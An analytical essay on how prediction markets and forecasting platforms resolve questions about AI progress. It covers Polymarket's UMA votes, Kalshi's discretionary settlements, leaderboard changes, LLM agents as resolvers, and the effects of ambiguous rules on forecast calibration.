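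Forecasters sometimes judge their own work. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025, and later graded its predictions for 2025. On the measurable predictions, they estimated that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. This figure is a rate of progress, not the share of predictions that came true. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years and one month. The authors know better than anyone what they meant by a vague passage, but they have a reputation to protect. An outside grader could check the measured quantities fairly easily, but would have more room to disagree about whether the descriptions without numbers resembled real events.

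### Keeping to the intention, and predicting the judge

The best argument for judgement is that written rules can produce answers nobody intended. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. It would resolve Yes if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, which, read literally, might include missing an important meeting because he was stuck in a lift. Such cases are rare, but prediction markets resolve thousands of questions a month. If one question in a thousand has such a problem, the chance of at least one among 2,000 is 86%.

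Similar cases have already come up in frontier AI. A judge who knew the purpose of a question about open models would have ignored the Arena rank of the Llama 4 Maverick version that nobody could download. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a judge could have considered whether a score of 50% on the new version was as impressive as 50% on the old one.

Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* uses publicly announced and verified scores, but if the benchmark changes, the question's creator will use judgement to try to make a fair comparison. If that seems impossible, the market resolves at its current price. Traders would then have a reason to move the price just before resolution. Somebody who had bought Yes at 30% could profit if the price reached 45%, even if the rise had nothing to do with Chinese models' performance. Traders who expected this fallback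 would also start predicting each other's trades instead of the score.

Judgement has its own cost, which is that forecasters have to predict the judge. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about a program that learns from past trials to predict verdicts. It predicts what a jury will find, and a jury can convict an innocent person. For a judged question, the probability of a Yes is

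P(Yes) = P(true) × P(judge says Yes if true) + P(false) × P(judge says Yes if false).

Suppose a forecaster thinks an open model has a 30% chance of being at the frontier, and the judge would say Yes 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. The forecaster should put the chance of a Yes resolution at 41% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2). With a stricter judge, who would say Yes 60% of the time if the model is at the frontier and 5% of the time if it isn't, the forecast falls to 21.5%, even though the forecaster's belief about the model is the same.

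Traders guessed in this way on the Manifold market about Olympiad gold, which Yudkowsky or Christiano could resolve. Before the 2025 contest, they discussed whether the wording of Yudkowsky's forecast might lead him to accept an AI result achieved after it. One trader thought it was fair to test a new model on the most recent contest if it hadn't seen the problems, but added that the decision was up to the two judges. Traders who had read Yudkowsky's old posts closely had an advantage over those who knew only about AI and mathematics.

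Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten worried about a market on whether AI would be as big a political issue as abortion in 2028. The market might resolve Yes "based on vibes" about what people were discussing, even if abortion led on measures such as campaign funding. The creator could reduce that worry by saying beforehand how to weigh funding against public conversation. A judge of frontier AI could likewise say in advance how to weigh Arena against private tests, and how much a low price should count.

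Publishing practice decisions would help too. Two judges could separately resolve the same 100 old questions and compare their answers. If each said No to 90 of them at random, they would still agree on about 82, so agreement on 85 would be a poor result. Agreement on 98 would give forecasters some reason to think that it mattered little who judged.

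## Who decides when the rules run out

When a question depends on one person's judgement, that person can also deal with surprises. A fixed rule may not cover every case. For example, Arena might rearrange its leaderboards, or a company might release a model in a way that fits neither category in the rules. Somebody then has to choose an answer, and who that is depends on the platform.

### The four procedures

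Polymarket has the most elaborate procedure. It leaves disputes to UMA, an outside service that lets holders of its digital tokens vote. Polymarket's documentation sets out up to four steps:

1. Somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who proposes the wrong outcome, or proposes one too early, loses the bond.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market pays out.
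3. A dispute leads to a second proposal, which stands unless somebody disputes it too.
4. After a second dispute, people argue the case on the chat platform Discord for 24 to 48 hours, and then UMA token holders vote for about two days.

A disputed market takes four to six days in all. The bond is small relative to a large position. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 shares that would become worthless under the proposed outcome, and that two failed disputes would cost $1,500. Disputing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1,500 / 21,500, or about 7%.

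Kalshi decides unclear cases itself. It normally pays by the day after a contract expires, but its terms for AI contracts and its contract on top-ranked models both let it review the outcome first "at its sole discretion". Another rule lets Kalshi settle, as it sees fit, any ambiguity that the contract doesn't address.

Metaculus administrators apply the question's text and can annul a question instead of choosing an answer, as they did with the 2026 part of the question about frontier open-source AI. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%. Annulment is easier for Metaculus than for an exchange, which holds traders' money and has to pay it to somebody.

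Manifold lets a market's creator decide how it resolves, though moderators can overturn the decision. Some creators defer to another market, as the creator of *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* did by promising "the exact same result" as Kalshi's equivalent market, except for ties. If Kalshi used its discretion to pay 74 cents to one side and 26 cents to the other, the creator would have to decide whether to copy those percentages.

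### Who votes on Polymarket disputes

In 2026 the Wall Street Journal analysed a year of UMA voting, in an article that Mint republished. The Journal directly linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the contract. Nothing in UMA's system prevents this. Votes count in proportion to the tokens a voter holds, most voters are anonymous, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

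Polymarket responded that only 0.2% of its contracts trigger a UMA vote. James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He blamed the complaints on a small number of traders who had lost money.

All these statements could be true. If the two sets of figures cover the same contracts, about one contract in 2,500 went to a vote in which a voter had a stake. But the 0.2% is a share of contracts, not money, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume on disputed Polymarket events at about $972 million. The total number of contracts may also include many that nobody would dispute. If a market on the best AI company has a separate contract for each of ten companies, most of the outcomes are obvious by the deadline.

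The 0.2% also doesn't measure how often rules are unclear, because a trader who thinks a proposal is wrong may not bother to dispute it over a few dollars. Metaculus' annulment rate is 40 times higher, but the two rates can't be used to compare the quality of the platforms' questions, because an annulment and a vote are different events and the platforms ask different kinds of questions.

The Journal's figures don't show that voters with a stake changed any result. A voter with few tokens has little influence on the result, and some voters may have worked out the answer before they bet. One voter, known as Scout, told the Journal that people without money at stake spent "five minutes max" on a dispute, while people like him had a reason to do the research. That's plausible, but his stake would also give him a reason to vote for his own side even if the research went against it.

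Scout had sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a startup that votes on behalf of token holders. UMA.rocks fired him in April 2026 over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denies. UMA.rocks cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes, enough to turn a 49% to 43% defeat into a 51% to 49% win.

UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority, which it says pushes them towards the correct outcome. This works if voters expect one another to vote correctly. A voter who is 80% sure that the answer is Yes, but expects most others to vote No, can expect to avoid the fine by voting No. So a lopsided vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In one dispute, voters with 87% of the tokens voted that a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon covered the militant group Hezbollah, but some of them may only have been predicting the majority.

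When a contract is about which company ranks first on Arena, the published table gives voters an obvious answer to agree on. If the contract were instead about whether a model was "frontier-level", with no definition of the term, voters would have to guess what the others thought.

Polymarket's staff resolved disputes until early 2022, when the company settled a case with a US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and began handing disputes to UMA. Relying on scattered voters helped Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US rules. Nic Carter, an investor, told the Journal that Polymarket should take the responsibility back. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements.

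The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reported in October that new Polymarket contracts would be able to use UMA, Chainlink (a data service) or other sources. In late November, Polymarket's documentation still listed UMA for prediction markets and Chainlink only for bets on whether a price, such as bitcoin's, would go up or down. Those bets need no vote because a fixed calculation determines the result. Rank contracts could in principle be settled the same way with a feed of Arena's table, but they would then pay out even if the table was wrong.

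### Clarifications while people are trading

A platform can also publish a clarification to settle an unclear rule before anyone votes. Polymarket's clarifications can't change "the fundamental intent of the question", and UMA voters should consider them.

Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero*, another Wall Street Journal article, describes a contract on whether Strategy, a company that hoards bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some the week before. Trading was still open because of a dispute, and Hunter Guo, a student, bought thousands of Yes shares. Polymarket then stated in a note that the news had to be public by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. Guo lost $35,000. In total, 1,838 accounts had bet $3.8 million on Yes.

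Guo argued that under the rule, the outcome depended on whether Strategy had sold bitcoin by the deadline, not on whether "the world discovered it". Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had excluded late information before, and that a market might never close if new evidence could always reopen it. UMA's voters sided with Polymarket, with No getting 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The vote was only a limited check on Polymarket because voters were supposed to consider the note they were in effect reviewing.

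The same dispute could arise over an AI capability that a company announces just after the deadline, unless the rules specify how late the evidence may arrive.

Kalshi's clarifications have caused similar complaints. In January 2026, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Kalshi opened a market on who would "officially lead" the country on 1 June. For months traders favoured the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez. The price of her contracts crashed and the price of Maduro's soared after Kalshi announced on 15 April that the market would resolve to Maduro if it expired that day, because Venezuelan state institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president.

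A trader had pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi's staff in March, a day after posting about "a serious mispricing opportunity". Kalshi said that traders can't profit from such reports because they can't predict what it will decide. But a trader can expect to profit without being certain of the decision. A contract that costs 10 cents is a good buy if there is a 25% chance that a clarification will make it worth $1, and reporting the ambiguity makes a clarification more likely.

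In June 2026 the CFTC proposed rules that listed "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract. A contract on "frontier-level" AI that doesn't define the term would be an obvious candidate.

### When the leaderboard changes

Arena has changed its name, address and layout while questions that depended on it were open. Kalshi's AI terms give an old Hugging Face address, from when the research group LMSYS ran the leaderboard. In 2026 Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* still listed the source as the "Chatbot Arena LLM Leaderboard", at LMArena's address. A person can usually work out which page the writer meant, but a resolver who followed the old address literally might find an outdated table or nothing.

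Layout changes can be harder to handle, because the new site may have several tables where the old one had one obvious choice. Good Judgment Open launched its question about the top-ranked organisation in December 2024, when OpenAI was first with a score of 1366. The rules named Chatbot Arena and the column "Rank* (UB)" but no particular table. On 27 May 2025, Good Judgment Open added a note that the source had changed its layout and that it would use the "Text Arena" leaderboard to resolve the question.

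That was the natural choice for a question about language models and chatbots, and the note came more than five months before the deadline. The question later resolved to Google, which had a 93% chance in the final crowd forecast. A similar choice in November 2026 would have decided the winner, because Google led the text table and Anthropic led the web development table. The note didn't specify the style control setting.

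Question writers can specify in the rules what happens if the source disappears. If Arena closed permanently, the Polymarket contract for June would use "another resolution source", which it doesn't name. The choice of replacement could decide who wins, because the main rankings don't always agree on first place. Orrery's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* reproduces a contract on whether a model will score at least 1700 by the end of 2026, which resolves No if the source becomes permanently unavailable. This rule is clearer, but it means a bet on No can win because Arena closed, as well as because progress was slow.

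### What counts as a performance

A disputed market resolution from the Super Bowl in February 2026 appears to be better documented than any involving an AI-model market. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on who would perform in the halftime show. The rapper Cardi B came on stage during Bad Bunny's set, danced and mouthed lyrics, but had no microphone. According to *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026), people had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market, and Polymarket's had a volume of over $10 million.

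On Polymarket, the proposed answer was Yes, on the grounds that she had appeared live and in person. Somebody disputed it, but the final result was still Yes, as Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reported in March.

Kalshi defined "perform" more narrowly. Its rules, as quoted by the law firm Steptoe, said that "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" didn't count. But nobody could tell whether she had sung, so Kalshi stopped trading and used its discretion to settle at the last price, which was 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

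Cohen reported that Kalshi had returned all the money to its users, and Bloomberg wrote that it had "essentially" given refunds. For individual traders, settling at the last price is quite different from a refund:

| Contract bought | Settlement at the last price | Refund | If Kalshi had chosen Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes at 10 cents | 26 cents | 10 cents | $1 |
| Yes at 60 cents | 26 cents | 60 cents | $1 |
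| No at 50 cents | 74 cents | 50 cents | Nothing |
| No at 90 cents | 74 cents | 90 cents | Nothing |

Anyone who bought Yes early at 10 cents made a profit, while anyone who paid 60 cents lost more than half their money. One Yes holder complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700. That would match the shortfall on 5,000 contracts that each paid 74 cents less than they would have if the question had resolved Yes. The CFTC pointed out that platforms operate under their own rulebooks, which it doesn't write.

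A contract on the release of an AI model could easily run into the same problem. Even if the rules defined a closed beta precisely, the platform might be unable to find out how a company chose its first customers.

Steptoe advises platforms to test their wording against awkward cases before trading opens, and to say in advance how they will handle ambiguity. It also recommends limits on a platform's discretion. If those limits force a platform to choose Yes or No, it will sometimes have to do so without enough evidence.

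### Language models as resolvers

Voters can have conflicts of interest and administrators are slow, so a language model might look like a good replacement. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch tested this by having AI agents write questions and later resolve them.

The agents started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. They covered events between October and December 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug.

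In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. If their answers differed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a fourth opinion. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions from the set. The system had made four mistakes on these, getting two answers the wrong way round and answering two questions it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate as (4 + 1) / (100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The added numbers represent having no prior opinion about the rate. At 4.9%, about 73 of the 1,499 answers would be wrong.

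Three questions in the same sample needed annulment, an estimated rate of 3.9%. Bosse and colleagues therefore describe about 96% of their questions as verifiable and unambiguous, and say this is better than Metaculus' record. The evidence for that comparison is thin, because the interval around their estimate, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes Metaculus' rate of 8%. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions judged them less favourably. They accepted 75%, called 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

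An accuracy of about 95% is good for routine work, but it probably overstates how well the system would handle disputes. The filters had already removed any question that an agent might struggle to resolve, and those are the kind of questions that lead to disputes.

The agents were especially poor at recognising that a question had no answer, and the system caught only one of the three questions in the sample that needed annulment. Claude made all five annulments, and Gemini on its own wouldn't have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. On the Super Bowl contract, such a resolver might have accepted an article that said Cardi B performed without checking further.

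The agents also had trouble with pages that load data only after a click, and with proving that something hadn't happened. One question was about what a US government page had listed during a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a plausible "last updated" date and answered. Claude, with some prompts, found archived copies from the right period. An agent that resolved an Arena contract days late would have the same difficulty, because it would need the table as it stood at noon on 31 December, with the right style control setting. Saving a copy of the table at the check time would solve most of this problem.

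Using several agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent, which had different instructions, on about 100. Disagreement is still a useful warning. The three agents split on 131 questions, which a person could check in about 28 hours at the expert's average of 13 minutes each, compared with 325 hours for the full set. This check would miss mistakes that all three agents made.

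For a question about a leaderboard rank, an agent could therefore propose the answer and leave disagreements and possible annulments to people. Polymarket's procedure already allows this, because anyone can make the first proposal and anyone can dispute it.

Wen and colleagues study the harder job of replacing the vote. They test whether language models with web access can match the quality of UMA's decisions. Agreement with past votes would be an imperfect test, because a model that matched every result would repeat any mistakes made by voters who favoured the side they had bet on.

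## What the definition does to probabilities and calibration

A doubtful resolution costs some traders money, and it also affects everyone who reads the price as a forecast. When the rules have more than one plausible reading, forecasters have to guess which reading the resolver will choose as well as what will happen. The probability of a Yes is therefore a sum over the readings:

P(Yes) = P(reading 1) × P(Yes under reading 1) + P(reading 2) × P(Yes under reading 2) + …

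A forecaster might give a 15% chance that there will be a frontier-level open model by the end of the year if "frontier-level" means matching the best closed model, and 70% if it means being within six months of it. If the resolver is equally likely to choose either reading, the forecast should be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 70%, or 42.5%. That is a fair price for a Yes share, but the forecaster doesn't think either event has a 42.5% chance.

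Suppose two people both give 15% on the strict reading of a question about open models and 70% on the loose one. If one is 80% sure the resolver will be strict and the other is 80% sure the resolver will be lenient, they should forecast 26% and 59%. The 33-point gap comes entirely from their views of the resolver, though it may look like a disagreement about open models. Forecasters can also give the same number while holding different beliefs about open models. With even odds on a strict or lenient resolver, someone who gives 15% and 70% on the two readings should forecast 42.5%, and so should someone who gives 40% and 45%.

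The price can also move sharply without any news about AI. If the platform clarifies that it will use the strict reading, the forecast should fall from 42.5% to 15% the same day. On a price chart, this would look as if traders had become less confident in open models.

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a paper on how Polymarket settles its contracts, lists a 50–50 payout alongside Yes and No, and a contract's price can reflect the chance of all three. If traders give Yes a 30% chance and a 50–50 split a 10% chance, a Yes share is worth $0.30 + 0.5 × $0.10, or 35 cents. Reading that price as a 35% chance of Yes would overstate the probability by five percentage points.

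Ambiguity also makes good scores harder to get. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, a forecaster who knew in advance which reading would apply would expect 0.255 on the strict question and 0.42 on the loose one, an average of about 0.34. A forecaster who doesn't know and says 42.5% would expect 0.49, hardly better than the 0.50 for always saying 50%, even though both forecasters could be perfectly calibrated.

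### How resolutions can spoil a good record

The next three calculations use invented rates for illustration. Each starts with forecasters whose probabilities are exactly right and shows how their record can still look wrong.

The simplest problem is random error. If the resolver gets a share e of answers the wrong way round, an event with probability p can resolve Yes in two ways. It can happen and get the right answer, with probability p(1 − e), or not happen and get the wrong one, with probability (1 − p)e. Together these give

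rate of Yes resolutions = p(1 − 2e) + e

With e = 10%, sound 90% forecasts come true only 82% of the time, so the forecaster looks overconfident.

| True probability | Resolves Yes if 5% of answers are wrong | Resolves Yes if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 68% | 66% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 99% | 94% | 89% |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that wrong resolutions can reward excessive caution. The paper considers the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the declared answer. A 99% forecast of the true answer receives a penalty of 0.01 if the resolver is right and 4.6 if the resolver is wrong, so one such mistake adds as much penalty as about 458 correct resolutions. If 10% of resolutions are wrong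 and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a forecaster who keeps every forecast between 17% and 83% gets a slightly lower average penalty (0.582) than one who reports the true probabilities (0.600).

Actual error rates are probably lower than 10% on routine questions. Paleka and some of the same colleagues had earlier found error rates of 1–5% when they resolved questions with an AI search tool. At those rates, well-calibrated 90% forecasts would come true between 86% and 89% of the time. Random errors could therefore explain a few points of apparent overconfidence, but not a forecaster whose 90% predictions come true 70% of the time.

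The errors may also be mostly in one direction. If 10% of true Yeses become Noes and no Noes become Yeses, events forecast at 90% resolve Yes 81% of the time, and events forecast at 10% resolve Yes 9% of the time. The forecaster then seems overconfident about likely events but almost perfectly calibrated on unlikely ones. A strict technicality, such as a rule that pays nobody after a tie, can have this effect if forecasters haven't allowed for it.

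Annulments cause a different distortion because they remove questions from the record. If 100 questions each have a true probability of 40%, about 40 of the events will happen. If the platform then annuls half of the Yes cases and 10% of the No cases, about 20 Yeses and 54 Noes remain, so Yes makes up 20 / 74, or 27%, of the scored questions. Forecasters who correctly said 40% will look too optimistic about AI.

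Yes cases could plausibly be harder to resolve. If no model comes near a threshold, the answer is clearly No, but if a model passes one version of a test and fails another, the platform may annul the question. If it annuls Yes and No cases equally often, calibration doesn't suffer. The bias is also much smaller at Metaculus' historical annulment rate of about 8%. That rate could come from annulling 14% of Yes cases and 4% of No cases, which would turn the 40% into 37%.

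The third problem is that one ruling can decide many questions. Say 20 questions all depend on whether a model available only to selected companies counts as released. If the correlation between any two answers is 0.5, the questions provide about as much information as

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9 independent questions.

For forecasts of 50%, the share that resolves Yes would typically differ from 50% by about 11 points with 20 independent questions, and by about 36 points with 20 questions whose correlation is 0.5. Adding more questions at that correlation barely helps, because even a thousand would be no more informative than two independent ones. A lower correlation still matters. In the example with 15% and 70%, if one ruling decided how to read all 20 questions and nothing else linked them, the correlation would be 0.31 and the questions would be about as informative as three independent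 ones.

When one ruling affects several questions, forecasters can also gain by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether a whole series of later tosses is biased towards heads or tails. The best honest forecast for each toss is 50%, but over a long series, someone who bets everything on one bias will almost always beat the honest forecaster if they guess right. In a tournament with 20 linked AI questions, a forecaster could do the same by assuming a particular ruling. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest said they had deliberately chosen answers to maximise their chance of winning, not the accuracy of each answer.

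### Similar headlines at different prices

Comparing prices on markets with nearly the same headline but different rules gives some idea of how much definitions matter. But a gap between two prices doesn't have to come from the rules. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) studied over 100,000 events on ten platforms from 2018 to 2025. About 6% were on more than one platform at the same time, and prices on markets with equivalent rules still differed by 2–4% on average.

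Gebele and Matthes attribute these gaps to the difficulty of trading across platforms, not to disagreement about the events. If Yes costs 60 cents on one platform and No costs 37 cents on another, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and be sure of getting a dollar. But the trader can't cancel one position against the other, so the money stays tied up until both markets resolve, and a 3% profit isn't very attractive if resolution takes a year.

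Different rules also make the profit uncertain. Kalshi and Polymarket both have markets on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi uses a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses one at LaGuardia Airport. A trader who buys Yes on one and No on the other can lose both bets. The same could happen with two contracts on Arena's leader if first place changed between their check times.

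The gap between two contracts' prices is easiest to interpret when one contract's rule is stricter in every case. Kalshi's year-end contract for 2025 had a no-ties rule, while Polymarket's had a tiebreak. With the same style control setting and check time, Google could win on Polymarket without winning on Kalshi, but not the other way round. The Polymarket price minus the Kalshi price should then equal the chance that Google wins only because of the tiebreak. However, ordinary differences between platforms could fully explain a gap of three cents.

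Real prices from August 2025 are weak evidence at best of how the definition affects probabilities. According to Cryptonews' *预测平台投资者押注Gemini成AI赢家 ChatGPT支持率不足20％* (2025), Kalshi traders gave Google's Gemini 59%, ChatGPT 19% and Grok 15% in the year-end contract. Polymarket traders also had Google well ahead but put Grok above OpenAI. Both platforms used Arena's leaderboard. ChatGPT and Grok were only four points apart on Kalshi, so a modest difference between platforms could have reversed their order even under identical rules.

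The three Kalshi prices add up to 93%, which leaves about 7% for every other company and for a tie, which would pay nobody. Arena had warned the month before that ties would become more common. Traders may have had good reasons to think a tie unlikely, but perhaps some of them priced the contract from its headline without accounting for the tie rule.

Polymarket's markets with style control on and off should be the best test, because they share a platform, leaderboard and deadline. But prices for both versions at the same moment are hard to find. Accrue's copy of the $2.4 million December 2025 market with style control on shows only the settled prices. Google won both that market and the much larger one on the "best" model, so we can't tell from the results whether traders had priced the two differently.

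#### Two questions under one headline

In March 2026, Prediction Hunt, a site that compares prices across platforms, put two contracts under the headline "Which AI company will have the best coding model at the end of 2026?" One was Kalshi's LiveBench contract, and the other was Polymarket's contract on the first company to reach 1550 on Arena's text leaderboard, which is about chat rather than coding.

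Prediction Hunt showed Anthropic leading, with an average of 37.8% and a 22.5-point gap between the platforms, which implies about 49% on Kalshi and 26.5% on Polymarket. The Kalshi figure matches the 49% in a copy of Octagon AI's page from 19 March. The gap is several times larger than the 2–4% that Gebele and Matthes found between equivalent markets, so most of it probably comes from the difference between the questions. One difference is that some company will certainly lead LiveBench, but possibly none will reach 1550 in time.

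The average of 37.8% is a real-life version of the 42.5% at the start of this section. A reader who trusted the headline would take the average as Anthropic's chance of having the best coding model. Kalshi's traders put that chance 11 points higher, and Polymarket's traders weren't forecasting it.

Prices from the following months also suggest that the choice of leaderboard matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

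| Kalshi contract for the end of 2026 | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best coding average on LiveBench | 19 March | 49% | 28% | Octagon AI |
| Best coding average on LiveBench | 10 June | 62% | 31% | Solflare |
| Best AI on Arena | 14 August | 66.2% | 14.5% | Lance! |
| Best coding average on LiveBench | 27 August | About 60% | Not given | SUN MEDIA |

The June prices for LiveBench come from Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, and the Arena prices come from *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026), an article on the Brazilian sports site Lance!. Anthropic's price was above 60% for both leaderboards, while OpenAI's was about twice as high for LiveBench as for Arena. But the prices are from dates two months apart, and for part of that time the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, Claude Fable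 5. Prices from the same day would make a much stronger comparison.

Lance! also gives a same-day example of how much the word "release" can matter. On 14 August, Kalshi's traders gave Anthropic a 17% chance of publicly releasing Mythos before 2027. Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5 in June for a small group of approved organisations. The probability would have been close to 100% if the question had asked whether the model existed or whether any outsider could use it.

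#### One rule and a 25-point gap

Forecasts can also differ widely under the same rules. On 27 August 2026, SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compared the price of Kalshi's LiveBench contract with the forecasts of a panel. Anthropic was trading near 60 cents, while the panel's median was 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. The panel also gave 9.5% to a company that Kalshi hadn't listed. If such a company won, all nine contracts would pay nothing.

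SUN MEDIA describes a panel of eight experts but names none of them, and its term for the group, "AI評審團", could mean either a panel on AI or a panel of AI models. If the panelists were copies or close relatives of the same model, they could share one mistake. Seven of the eight gave the same main reason for uncertainty, which was that OpenAI hadn't yet released a version of GPT-5.6 under its Codex brand for programming.

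Anthropic led LiveBench at the time by 85.99 to 83.94, and OpenAI had four of the top six models. The traders and the panel apparently disagreed about whether that two-point lead would last through four months of new releases. Their probabilities differed by about 25 points, more than the gap between Prediction Hunt's two different questions. The size of a gap alone therefore can't show whether people disagree about the definition or about the technology.

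### How well people have forecast AI progress

A good calibration record can be easy to get. The December 2025 Polymarket market listed 18 outcomes, and only one could win. A forecaster who gave each of them 1/18, or 5.6%, would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about AI. Someone who gave Google 60% would have looked badly calibrated, because Google won and so 100% of their 60% forecasts came true. Paleka and colleagues make the same point with the example of 100 cardinals who might become Pope.

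From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Forecasters made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions that had resolved, presumably on the scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. Many questions were still open, so this score may not be typical. The score also depends on how often the answer was Yes. If 18% of those resolved questions had resolved Yes, someone who said 18% every time would have scored 0.148.

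In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 forecasters, some subject experts and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of their short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on three benchmarks than either group had forecast, and that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

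The most detailed recent record comes from AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, which surveyed 421 people for their forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result 80% of the time.

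| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
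| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, which is almost exactly right. But the intervals cover only five results, so if one benchmark had turned out very differently, well over a hundred intervals could have missed at once. The survey is good evidence that this group forecast these five benchmarks well in 2025, but it is weak evidence of how well the group would forecast the next five.

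The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating for each of four kinds of risk. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, 65% for model autonomy and 40% for persuasion. The first three resolved Yes. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, so that question had no answer.

On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, the three resolved questions average 0.515, slightly worse than the 0.5 from always forecasting 50%. With the persuasion question included, the average would have been 0.466 if it had resolved No and 0.566 if it had resolved Yes, so whether the forecasters seem better or worse than chance depends on that one missing resolution.

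A separate panel of experts underestimated progress by more. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

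The gap looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts' 14% corresponds to about two. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2's 33% runs from about 15% to 58%. The forecast was probably too low, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

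LiveCodeBench also changes its problems regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the question will resolve to at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets, so the forecast is for the best score on any set, which makes a high result more likely. A model that can solve 20% of such problems has a 16% chance of solving at least five out of 15. With four sets, its chance of doing so at least once is 51%. An expert who was thinking of a typical score would therefore forecast too low, even if they judged the models correctly.

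### Misjudged progress or misread rules

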